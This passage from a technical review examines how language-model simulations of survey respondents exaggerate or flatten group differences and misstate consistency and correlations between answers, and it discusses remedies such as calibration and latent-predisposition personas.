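| Gemma, federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
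| GPT-6.1 Sol, five policy subjects | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| A second human sample | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

In every case, the simulated parties were too far apart and their members too alike. The models differed more in how alike they made party members than in how far apart they placed the parties. Qwen and Gemma exaggerated the gap between parties by similar amounts, but Qwen kept most of the spread within parties, while Gemma lost about 40% of it.

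The variance share is so far from the human value because it combines both errors. The ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol is 7.56, and no share can exceed 100%, so party explains at most 13% of the variation among real respondents to the policy survey. The model's other ratios suggest that the figure is about 10%, in which case party would explain about three-quarters of the variation among the model's simulated respondents.

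These errors matter to a researcher who uses simulated respondents to plan a survey of real people. The number of respondents needed to detect a gap between two groups is proportional to

(standard deviation within groups / gap)².

For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is (0.41/2.23)² = 0.034 times the human value, so the planned survey would have about a thirtieth of the respondents it needs. For Qwen on the same questions, it would have about a quarter.

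### Better toplines with the same exaggeration

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that a builder can greatly improve the toplines without improving the differences between groups. They gave four models the demographic profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, and asked each model for either a single answer or a percentage for each option.

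The table shows results for three of the models on the General Social Survey. Topline error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human answer shares. The excess is the share of variance that a trait such as political views explains in the simulation, minus the share it explains among people. Each excess figure is a median over 8 to 12 question-trait pairs.

| Model | Topline error: single answer | Topline error: percentages | Excess variance share: single answer | Excess variance share: percentages |
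|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 4.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 8.1 points | 10.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 5.1 points | 3.1 points |

Asking for percentages reduced the topline error by a factor of four to eight, but the excess grew for both Claude models and shrank only for Llama. In the worst cases, the excess was far above the median. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models. They explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in a model.

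Chen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a company used the simulations to decide which group to target. The models exaggerated the gap between the highest and lowest groups by a factor of two to four, and the company would have targeted the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of comparisons on the World Values Survey, the simulated gap was at least 25 points when the real gap was 10 points or less.

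Sample size may account for part of this. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys, but had only about 100 simulated respondents per question. If 100 people, half of whom say yes, are split at random into five groups of 20, the shares saying yes in the highest and lowest groups will differ by about 26 points on average, and group membership will appear to explain about 4% of the variation. Chance could therefore produce many of the false gaps and much of the median excess, but not a variance share of 67% where the real one is 1.5%. A builder can avoid this problem by drawing a human sample with the same group sizes as the simulated one and calculating its gaps in the same way.

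#### Countries

Chen and colleagues found the same excess when they grouped respondents by country. On the World Values Survey, group membership explained too much of the variation in nearly every comparison for the two Claude models and the larger Llama. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found that their models' answers varied too little between countries.

Both results are possible if the spread within countries shrinks proportionally more than the differences between them. Suppose the variance among real people is 0.10 between countries and 0.90 within them, so country explains 10% of the total. If a simulation has a variance of 0.05 between countries and 0.15 within them, its countries differ less than the real ones, but country explains 25% of the variation. A builder who reports only this share could conclude that the simulated countries are too far apart when they are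 too close together, so the builder also needs to report the gap between countries and the spread within them.

### Differences that disappear

Researchers also use the word "flatten" for two different errors, which makes their results seem to conflict more than they do. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson warned in 2025 that language models can flatten identity groups, meaning that they portray members of a group as more alike than they are. Bang and colleagues found a narrow spread within parties, which supports that warning. Chen and colleagues use "flatten" to mean reducing the differences between groups, and they report the opposite of that.

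Wang and colleagues also use "flattening" for differences between groups, and they found a great deal of it. They tested eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on two American surveys, a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality and a 2023 survey about national identity and citizenship. For each question, they gave a model eight of a respondent's other answers and a profile with 15 demographic fields, and the model returned a probability for each option.

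The researchers then looked at pairs of groups, such as Black and White respondents, whose real answers differed by at least 5 points and by more than chance would explain. The two surveys contained about 2,500 such differences. Each counted as reproduced if the simulated answers differed by the same standard in the same direction, reversed if they did so in the opposite direction, and missed otherwise. For comparison, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to other respondents' answers to the same questions, using the same profiles and earlier answers.

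With the profile in the prompt, the typical model missed 55% of the real differences, compared with 19% for the regression. The model's differences were typically about a fifth of the real size, while the regression's were 74% of the real size in the Pew survey and 55% in the other. Because the regression also underestimated the differences, part of the apparent shrinkage may come from selecting differences that were large in the human sample, some of them by chance.

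In the Pew survey, the share who did not want the federal government to prioritise reducing economic inequality was 20 percentage points lower among Black respondents than among White respondents. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression gave a difference of 17 points.

The models got the direction of some group differences wrong. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to deny that ensuring an adequate retirement income is the federal government's job, but in seven models atheists were more likely to deny it. About one in nine of the differences that the models detected had the wrong sign, including almost half of those by ethnic origin in the survey on national identity.

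#### Circumstances and attitudes

The models did much better on questions about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on questions about their attitudes. For the last row of this table, Wang and colleagues gave each respondent the profile of a randomly chosen person, then grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt.

| Share of real differences reproduced, Pew survey | Circumstances | Attitudes |
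|---|---|---|
| Regression fitted to human answers | 92% | 77% |
| Typical model, respondent's own profile | 76% | 22% |
| Typical model, random profile, grouped by that profile | 64% | 17% |

Most of the differences between groups therefore remained even when the prompt combined a person's earlier answers with a random profile. Income is the clearest example. Respondents earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. With random profiles, the typical model produced a 51-point difference between these income groups when its answers were grouped by the income in the prompt, but only a 2-point difference when they were grouped by the respondent's actual income.

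Wang and colleagues call this label-following. Because of it, a simulation can pass a common test, reproducing known differences between groups, while using little information about individuals. A population built from marginals has no real individuals behind its personas, so the model can only follow the labels. How accurate its group differences are then depends on what the model associates with each label, and those associations seem much more accurate for wealth than for opinions.

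The random profiles also show that toplines can improve without the model reproducing group differences. When the prompts contained no earlier answers, adding the respondent's own profile brought the toplines 8 to 10 points closer to the human ones, and adding a random person's profile did about as well. But the typical model reproduced 40% of the real group differences in the Pew survey with the respondent's own profile, and only about 1% with a random one.

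#### Testing one trait at a time

A builder can test the effect of a single label by changing that field of a persona and keeping the rest fixed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this in their audit of Lithuanian employees and found that the models' answers changed with every demographic field they were given. The researchers warn that this sensitivity can create demographic effects that the human data do not support. If a company used the simulated respondents to check another system for bias, it could wrongly certify that system as fair.

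Changing "secondary school" to "university" in a persona keeps the person's age and job the same, but real graduates and non-graduates differ in both. A builder should therefore compare the effect of this change with the association between education and answers in the human data, controlling for the other fields in the persona.

Leaving a trait out of the profile can also weaken the simulated differences between groups defined by that trait. When Wang and colleagues cut the profiles from 15 fields to ten, removing religion, the typical model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%. For groups still named in the profile, the share reproduced fell by at most 2.5 points as the profiles became shorter. A builder should include the traits that define the groups to be compared, but adding invented detail does not help. Synthetic personas with nine fields, including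 exact age, occupation and city, gave less accurate toplines and group shares than no profile, while four-field versions of the same personas gave more accurate ones.

### Why studies find both exaggeration and flattening

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to values. Depending on the topic, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

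The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This comparison mixes errors in the overall average with errors in the gap between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, and a model predicts 70% and 60%. The model gets the gap right but is off by 15 points for each group, while the survey average of 50% is off by 5. Subtracting the survey's average from its answers and the model's average from its answers before scoring isolates the gap.

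The choice of groups probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. Bang and colleagues studied party, and Chen and colleagues' most extreme results concern political views. Both are closely linked to political questions in public debate. Wang and colleagues found the greatest losses for religion and ethnic origin. Suchecki and Florès found that the persona attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. A model that works this way would exaggerate differences on that attribute and shrink those on the others.

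The results also depend on which groups are compared. Wang and colleagues counted only pairs of groups that differed noticeably in real life, so their test could not detect false differences between similar groups. Chen and colleagues also included pairs with small real differences, which a model can overstate by more than it can understate.

Almost unanimous answers can also understate the gap between groups. In the earlier two-party example, 90% of party A and 30% of party B say yes to the first question. Suppose a model gives 98% and 94% instead, a gap of only 4 points, because there is little room for a larger one near the top of the scale. Calibrating to the correct topline of 60% changes 37.5% of the simulated "yes" answers in each party to "no", which leaves 61% in party A and 59% in party B. The topline is now correct, but the gap has shrunk to 2.5 points, while the true gap is 60.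 The near-universal answers that Chapekis and colleagues report could therefore flatten differences between groups on some questions, even though the twins generally exaggerated them.

Larger models do not clearly solve the problem. In all five model families that Wang and colleagues ran at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 points more of the differences in the Pew survey. But the best models still reproduced only about 60%, compared with 82% for the regression. In Chen and colleagues' study, the larger models exaggerated the importance of demographic traits at least as much as the smallest one did. The most capable model in Bang and colleagues' comparison had the most extreme party results. One possible explanation for all three studies' results is that larger models respond more strongly to labels, which restores some missing differences and exaggerates others.

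Overall accuracy does not indicate which models get groups right. When Llama 3.1 8B received the profiles, its average error in group differences in the Pew survey fell by 1.9 points, but it reversed the direction of 104 more differences.

### What causes the errors

One possible cause is stereotyped text. Writers often mention a person's party or religion when it is relevant to that person's views, so text may describe typical members of a group more often than members who disagree with it. The reversed differences offer some support for this explanation. In the survey on national identity, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Six of the eleven models reversed this difference, but the regression did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that the respondents' answers do not support the reversal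 and that it is consistent with associations learned from text. They did not trace it to any training data, so this explanation is still an inference.

Another possible explanation is the training after pretraining that rewards a model for answers people prefer. If raters favour the most typical answer, the model may learn to give it more often than its pretraining text would justify. None of the comparisons above can test this, because all the models had been through such training or other instruction tuning. A direct test would give the same personas to one model before and after this stage. GPT-3, which Argyle and colleagues used before such training was common, understated the association between party and vote, but their design was too different to resolve the question.

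There is better evidence for a third cause, which is that the traits in a persona explain little of what people think. Suchecki and Florès estimate that a persona accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in real people's answers, so a model must spread its probability widely over the options for every persona. The models they tested did not. A regression with the same traits can still predict the right range of answers, so weak traits do not narrow the spread by themselves, and the error arises when a model treats them as strong predictors.

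Giving the model more facts about a person may not solve this. The detailed twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* were hardly more accurate than demographic personas, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such twins still answer like a typical member of their group.

In the two-party example, taking the most probable answer exaggerates the correlation and also widens the gap between the parties on the first question from 60 points to 100. This step comes after the model produces its probabilities, so a builder can measure its effect by comparing the gap and the spread before and after.

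### What party crosstabs repair

Calibrating answers separately within each party corrects both errors on every question in the crosstab, because it matches each party's full distribution of answers and therefore its average and standard deviation. For example, it widens Gemma's spread within parties on the policy survey from 56% of the human level to 100%. But the crosstab does not show which members of a party should move away from its usual answer, so calibration moves a random selection of those with the same simulated answer.

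Differences between other groups can remain wrong. Suppose party A contains equal numbers of Catholics and atheists, and 95% of the Catholics and 85% of the atheists say yes to a question. If a simulation reverses these figures, 90% of party A still says yes, so the party crosstab is correct. Monotone transport does not fix this, because it preserves the order of the personas within each party. The builder needs a crosstab by religion to detect the reversal, and reweighting to both crosstabs can correct it.

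Even then, the difference between religious groups may be wrong inside each party. The same two crosstabs can come from a 10-point gap in both parties or from a 20-point gap in one party and none in the other. Only a crosstab of religion within party can distinguish these cases, but its cells contain fewer people, so its percentages are less certain. Each trait the builder adds multiplies the number of cells.

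Party crosstabs also do not show how much members of a party differ in their overall views. The table applies Baldassarri and Gelman's example of four equally correlated opinions to the members of one party.

| Correlation within the party | Standard deviation of each answer | Standard deviation of members' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.79 |

If the true correlation between party members' answers to different questions is 0.15, a simulation that draws each answer independently makes members' overall views about 17% too uniform, and one that uses a correlation of 0.50 makes them about 30% too varied. Both simulated parties match the same crosstab as the true party. To detect the difference, a builder needs human responses that link each person's answers across questions, so that they can calculate how much members' averages vary within each party.

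## Checking whether one respondent is coherent and stable

A simulated party can have the right spread of answers because its members hold different views, or because each of them answers partly at random. A builder cannot tell which is true from one round of answers, and so has to question the same simulated people more than once.

Simulated respondents should be as consistent as real people, whose answers contain measurement error and who sometimes accept statements that contradict each other. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) therefore counts it as an error when simulated respondents are either more or less consistent than people. It combines eleven tests of synthetic surveys, draws on 20 sources of human data and compares nine models. The table shows its results for four checks on individual respondents.

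| Check | What the score counts | Real people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question twice | Same answer both times | 73% | 54% for Qwen, 99% for Gemma |
| Reword the question | Same answer to both wordings | 85% | 90% for Llama 4 Scout, 100% for the other eight |
| Ask about opposite statements | Both answers on the same side of the scale's midpoint | 8% | Up to 24% (Qwen) |
| Ask logically related questions | Belief falls at some step as scientific agreement rises | 48% | 0% for all nine |

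### The same question twice

To run the repeat check, the builder asks the same persona the same question in a new request. This request must not contain the earlier answer, which the model could copy, and the software must not return a stored response. The human figure for comparison can come from duplicate questions in one survey or from a second interview. The two figures are not interchangeable, because people have more time to change their minds between interviews than within one survey.

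The 73% comes from 194 people who filled in a personality questionnaire with three pairs of identically worded statements. Seven of the nine models repeated their answers more often than these people did.

A high percentage can also arise because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

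Suppose respondents repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question 73% of the time. If half of all answers are yes, chance produces 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.46. If 80% are yes, chance produces 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa is 0.16.

In an extreme case from their Lithuanian audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had GPT-5.4 mini rate the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, with 20 separate draws for each of 28 employees' profiles. It chose 2 in 552 of the 560 draws. Its average was close to the human average and its answers rarely changed between draws, but the simulated employees were nearly indistinguishable.

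### Different wordings

A paraphrase must keep the meaning of the original question. The 85% in the table comes from ValueConsistency, a collection of yes-or-no questions about values with alternative wordings. Chidichimo and colleagues dropped 19 of its 108 pairs because the new wording changed the scope or strength of the question, for example by replacing "should" with "necessary".

The perfect scores of eight models may overstate how stable simulated respondents are. The models had no personas in this test, and they answered each set of five questions in one request, so the different wordings appeared together. The human figure is also imprecise, since it comes from only 64 people.

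Bang and colleagues ran a version with personas. They wrote a second wording for all 14 questions in their survey of five policy subjects and asked each persona both. Every type of persona was less reliable than when the wording stayed the same. On Qwen, none of the six standard types exceeded 86% of human reliability, even with sharpening (a very low temperature). This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they answered identical questions both times.

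Translation changes the wording more drastically. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the same 30 employee profiles and the questionnaire in both Lithuanian and English. A model's average answer to a question differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. The employees answered only in Lithuanian, so we don't know how much their answers would have differed between the languages.

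### Opposite statements

Many questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, which are worded in the opposite direction from the rest of the scale. A respondent who agrees with "I like change" should usually disagree with "I don't like change". Chidichimo and colleagues count a contradiction whenever both answers fall on the same side of the midpoint. This is not necessarily a logical error, since someone who is talkative with friends and quiet at work could agree with both descriptions.

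Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time but contradicted itself on 21% of the pairs of opposite items, so a respondent can be stable without being coherent. Qwen contradicted itself most often, although its answer shares on another personality questionnaire were the most accurate of the nine models.

One possible cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. To measure it, a builder can convert the answers to a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree) and average the regular and reverse-keyed items without reversing any scores. Someone who gives 0.8 to "I like change" and 0.2 to its opposite averages 0.5. Someone who gives 0.8 and 0.6 averages 0.7, which indicates a tendency to agree.

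In the Lithuanian audit, 29 of 37 models agreed more than the employees did, but the average difference was only 0.24 human standard deviations. Individual models ranged from 0.54 below the employees (Claude Sonnet 5) to 1.26 above (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

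Acquiescence also distorts correlations. If some personas are more inclined than others to agree with any statement, statements on unrelated subjects will seem correlated, so a builder should measure acquiescence before interpreting the correlation matrix.

### Logically related questions

Logic limits how some answers can combine. The probabilities of rain and of no rain should add up to 100%, and rain with strong wind cannot be more likely than rain alone. The benchmark includes 27 such rules about the weather, with a tolerance of one percentage point. A builder should compare how often simulated and real respondents break each rule, and which rules the same person breaks together.

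In the test on scientific agreement, 686 people gave a likelihood from 0 to 100 for each of five supposed levels of agreement among scientists (50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99%). About 48% of them lowered their answer at least once as agreement rose. Some of these cases may reflect carelessness rather than real doubt, since even a one-point drop counts, but a simulation of survey answers should reproduce careless answers too.

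No simulated respondent gave a lower answer at a higher level. The models received all five levels in ascending order and returned five numbers together, which makes a steadily rising sequence easy to produce. A builder who asks about each level in a separate request might see some drops, but those drops might not resemble the ones in human answers.

### The order of options and questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) that models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. After the researchers adjusted for this, the answers moved towards an even split between the options. That year, Tjuatja and colleagues used 2,578 pairs of questions to test whether nine models shared the known biases of human respondents. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference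 over Probability Operators*, the models generally did not. Training on human preferences made them less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that do not.

A builder can test whether option order affects a model's answers by reversing the options in half of the prompts. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the numbers in place and reverses only their labels. If a model tends to choose 4 whatever its label, its answers to the two versions will correspond to opposite opinions.

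Order affects people's answers too, so the result needs a human comparison. In the 2024 American National Election Studies, a randomly chosen group of respondents saw the options for a question about attention to politics in reverse order. Chidichimo and colleagues replayed the experiment with 1,630 of the respondents' profiles.

| Respondents | Change in the share choosing the first category after reversal |
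|---|---|
| Real people | −4.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 points |
| Qwen | +0.5 points |
| Mistral Small | −10.6 points |

Three of these models barely reacted to a change that affected people, while Mistral Small reacted more than twice as strongly as people did. Older and smaller models can do even worse. Phi-3 Mini, which Williams and colleagues tested, showed large order effects whether or not it had been tuned on a group's writing, so the effects probably came from the underlying model.

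Randomising the order of the options averages out this bias, but the builder should randomise it separately for each question. If one persona saw every question with its options reversed, a model that tends to pick the first option would push all of that persona's answers in the same direction, creating correlations between unrelated questions.

Question order can also change answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) adapts a test from research on human surveys. For two yes-or-no questions, the QQ equality holds if the share of people who give the same answer to both is the same in either order. For example, if 50% say yes to both and 20% say no to both in one order, and 40% and 30% do so in the other, the order has changed people's answers, but the equality holds because the total is 70% each time. Passing this test is weak evidence of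 realism, because a model that ignores question order would also pass, and the paper shows that different mechanisms can produce order effects that satisfy the equality.

### Random answers that improve a correlation score

Inconsistent answers can make a badly built population look better. Suppose half of real people say yes to each of two questions, their answers to the two questions correlate at 0.15, and they repeat each answer 85% of the time. A simulation matches the shares, but its answers correlate at 0.60 and its personas always repeat them. If the builder replaces a random share w of the answers with coin flips, both the correlation between the questions and the test-retest reliability are multiplied by (1 − w)².

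| Population | Correlation | Error in correlation | Test-retest reliability | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 100% |
| A quarter coin flips | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Half coin flips | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 63% |
| All coin flips | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| Real people | 0.15 | | 0.70 | 85% |

Replacing half of the answers makes the correlation exactly right, and since the shares are also right, the joint distribution of the two answers matches the human one. Even a population that answers entirely at random has only a third of the original error. But the personas' underlying views are as closely connected as before. If the builder asked each persona both questions many times and averaged the answers, the averages would still correlate at 0.60. The same correction for noise gives 0.21 for the real people (0.15/0.70).

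Bang and colleagues found that common remedies for excess correlation work largely in this way. The remedies included raising the temperature, having the model write a backstory, and adding a reminder that people often combine opinions from different parties. On Qwen, the simulated respondents had only 33% to 59% of the reliability that people showed over ten days.

The table gives results for the policy survey after calibration to party crosstabs. Reliability is divided by the human value. The researchers used the other half of the survey to choose a temperature for each remedy, so some of the noise may come from the temperature rather than the added text.

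| Qwen personas | Correlation error | Reliability | Correlation error after sharpening | Reliability after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and political traits only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| With the reminder about mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| With a backstory in the style of Argyle and colleagues | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| With a short life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
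| A second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | | |

Sharpening made the respondents about as consistent as people, but every error rose to at least twice that of the second human sample, so the low errors in the first column depended on noise. Personas with the reminder or the life story still had lower errors than equally consistent personas without them, so both additions did loosen the connections between opinions a little.

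That noise would mislead anyone who simulated a panel. Between the two human interviews, 8.1% of answers crossed the scale's midpoint, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for Qwen with the remedies applied. A researcher would see about twice as much opinion change as in the human panel, although no persona had changed its views.

Asking for variety did not fix the correlations in the Lithuanian audit either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models to use the full scale and answer with the natural variability of a real person. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across the questionnaire rose from 0.82 to 0.99 points, closer to the human value of 1.19, but the pattern correlation with the human data fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees changed almost nothing.

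Some models change their answers less often than people do. In Bang and colleagues' tests, almost every type of persona on Gemma switched sides less often than people did. GPT-6.1 Sol's reliability was 1.38 times the human figure before calibration and equal to it after calibration to toplines. Similarly, in Chidichimo and colleagues' benchmark, the same Qwen model repeated itself too rarely and another version of Gemma did so too often. A builder therefore has to measure reliability for the model in use before deciding whether to add or remove randomness.

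To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues vary the temperature for each one, measure how the correlation error changes with reliability, and report the error where reliability is 90% of the human level. They treat 90% as good enough for a simulation, which is a lenient standard because people's real changes of mind already lower measured human reliability.

In the policy survey, the correlation between people's answers ten days apart was 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans, so a builder who adds noise should not assume that less partisan people need more of it. Converse's finding that people with little interest in politics give less stable answers may still hold, since partisanship is only a rough proxy for interest.

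### Stable answers that follow one trait

High reliability does not mean that the differences between simulated people are realistic. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė generated answers to the whole questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 employees. The median reliability of the scale scores across 31 models was 0.87, and 23 of the models reached at least 0.78, the average for people in published studies.

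They then examined the answers to "I don't like changes" more closely. Repeated answers from one persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points. The personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the real employees' answers. These figures imply a reliability of about

0.55² / (0.55² + 0.21²) = 0.87,

so nearly all the variation came from lasting differences between personas.

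Those differences had almost nothing to do with the real employees. A persona's average answer correlated with the answer of the employee it was based on at 0.05 for the typical model and 0.26 for the best one. No model could have predicted the answers well from a short profile. If a profile explained 19% of the variation, as Suchecki and Florès estimated for theirs, the correlation could be at most 0.44 (the square root of 0.19). But even the best model fell well below that limit, so the models also made poor use of the information they had.

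Most of the models relied on one field of the profile, the employee's rating of how personally relevant recent changes at work had been. The lower this rating, the more the simulated employee disliked change. The correlation between the two averaged −0.72, compared with −0.14 among all 263 real employees. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was −0.94. One employee had rated the changes 2 out of 10 for relevance and given the statement a neutral 3, but Gemini answered 4 or 5 in every draw. Another had rated the changes 9 out of 10 and given the statement a 4, but Gemini answered 2 in nineteen of the twenty draws and 1 in the other.

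These results come from one statement and 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. A population built from marginals has no real individuals to match, so the near-zero correlation with real answers matters less than the excessive influence of one trait. Repeating the question would not reveal that influence, because the model relies on the same trait every time. To detect it, the builder has to compare the correlation between the trait and the answer with the same correlation in human data.

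## Supplying the missing dependence between answers

If simulated opinions correlate too strongly or too weakly, adding more survey marginals cannot fix them. Information about how opinions combine has to come from another source, such as a theory of public opinion or complete questionnaires from real respondents. The more a method relies on linked human answers, the less its result counts as a population built from marginals, and the more likely it is that a Gaussian copula could replace the language model.

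### Stable departures from the party line

Bang and colleagues propose the method that needs the least human data. Their Latent-Predisposition Personas add three kinds of invented traits to the usual demographic and political ones. The invented traits are drawn at random, so the personas contain nobody's survey answers.

The first addition is political engagement: 25% of personas follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely follow it. The second is the importance of six values: tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism. Each value is equally likely to be "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the persona. The third is a position on every subject in the survey, relative to people who share the persona's general politics. For example, a strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate and noticeably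 more liberal on bank regulation.

Bang and colleagues make these departures more common as engagement falls, following Converse, who found looser belief systems among people less involved in politics. They determine each departure by drawing from a standard normal distribution and comparing the draw with cut-off points that depend on engagement. These cut-offs imply the following frequencies.

| Engagement | About the same as others with the same politics | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
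|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

The model then gives probabilities for each question separately. The researchers sharpen these with a temperature of 0.15, which makes each persona's answers more consistent, and use monotone transport to calibrate them to toplines or party crosstabs.

Departures of this kind weaken correlations without making people erratic. In the earlier example with coin flips, simulated answers correlated at 0.60 and never wavered, while real answers correlated at 0.15 and had a reliability of 0.70. Treat the simulated answers as scores with a variance of 1, and give each persona a lasting deviation on each question, unrelated across questions, with variance v. The correlation between personas' settled views becomes

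0.60 / (1 + v).

With v = 1.8 this is 0.21. Adding enough noise to lower reliability to 0.70 then reduces the observed correlation to 0.15, so both the reliability and the correlation match those of real people. Coin flips alone reached the right correlation only by cutting reliability to 0.25.

When calibrated to party crosstabs on the survey of five policy subjects, Qwen's personas had a correlation error of 1.68 and were 0.95 times as reliable as human respondents. Sharpened versions of the other personas had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 at similar reliability, and a second human sample had an error of 1.10. When asked again, simulated respondents crossed the midpoint of the scale about as often as people did (7.4% of answers, compared with 8.1%).

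The next table compares correlation errors at 90% of human reliability. "Best alternative" is the most accurate of the other persona types that could reach that level.

| Survey and model | Second human sample | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy subjects, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Five policy subjects, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
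| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method had the lowest error every time, but it closed only 18% to 66% of the gap between the best alternative and the second human sample. The smallest improvement, for Gemma on federal spending, could be due to chance.

#### What produces the improvement

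Removing the issue-specific departures raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. When Bang and colleagues replaced all the invented traits with hobbies and daily routines, the error rose to 2.10 on Qwen and 2.51 on Gemma, so the traits' benefit did not come from making the personas longer. Including the value priorities lowered the error on Qwen but raised it slightly on Gemma.

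The researchers also left the departures out of the prompt and used the same random draws to shift the demographic personas' probabilities directly. On Qwen, at 90% of human reliability, this reduced the error from 2.51 to 1.74, close to the full method's 1.65. Most of the gain on Qwen therefore required no knowledge of how opinions combine. On Gemma, the same shifts reduced the error only from 2.51 to 2.46, compared with 1.70 with the departures in the prompt.

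The departures are independent across subjects, so they weaken the correlation between every pair of subjects, including pairs that real people connect. This may explain why the average correlation across subjects on Qwen was close to the human figure (1.10 times it, compared with 1.06 for a second human sample), while the correlation error was still about 50% above that of the second sample. The method mostly removes false dependence and adds little information about which subjects are related.

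Stating departures also works only for subjects the persona mentions. When the researchers stated departures on three of the five policy subjects, correlations involving the other two were still 1.53 times the human figure, almost the same as with demographic personas. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question on a subject, which made correlations within subjects about twice as strong as in people. After calibration to party crosstabs, its error was 2.22, worse than the 1.91 it reached with a simple reminder that people hold mixed views.

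#### The individual answers used for tuning

The personas contain no individual answers, but Bang and colleagues used such answers to design them. They compared 32 versions of the personas, each with 12 settings for temperature or sharpening, against the linked answers of 311 people in one half of the policy survey. They kept the version with the best combination of correlation error and reliability. This choice set how often personas depart from their party and how much to sharpen their answers. For the other surveys and for Gemma, they changed only the phrases naming each subject.

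A builder who reuses these settings needs only toplines or crosstabs for the new population, so the simulated population still counts as built from marginals, though it depends slightly on one linked survey. The tables can be somewhat out of date. With crosstabs from the 2022 General Social Survey instead of 2024, the method still had the lowest error at 90% of human reliability on both models.

Bang and colleagues did not test a copula. On the policy survey, a copula fitted to the 311 people used for tuning would probably have done better than the personas. If it reproduced those people's correlations exactly, chance alone would give it an error of about 1.2, compared with 1.68 for the personas. But fitting a copula requires linked responses. A builder without them has to choose between the personas and independent draws from the crosstabs, which had an error of 1.97 and almost no reliability.

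### Personality scores from real people

A builder can also take the connections between people's traits from human data and use the model to infer how those traits affect new answers. *Beyond Persona Prompting*, published in November 2026, does this for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

The training data are 15,775 people's answers to a 50-statement personality questionnaire. A factor analysis gives each person a score on each of the five traits. The researchers feed these scores as numbers into a small language model through added weights, which they train to predict the person's answers to 30 of the statements. To create a population, they draw new sets of five scores from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the human scores. For each statement, the model then returns a probability for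 each possible answer, and the researchers sample an answer from those probabilities.

If each statement reflects one trait, and the traits account for all the dependence between answers, the correlation between two answers is

loading of statement A × correlation between their traits × loading of statement B,

where a loading is the correlation between a statement and its trait. Two statements with loadings of 0.7 correlate at 0.49 if they reflect the same trait, and at 0.15 if they reflect traits that correlate at 0.3. The correlation between traits comes from people. For statements outside the training data, the loadings have to come from the model.

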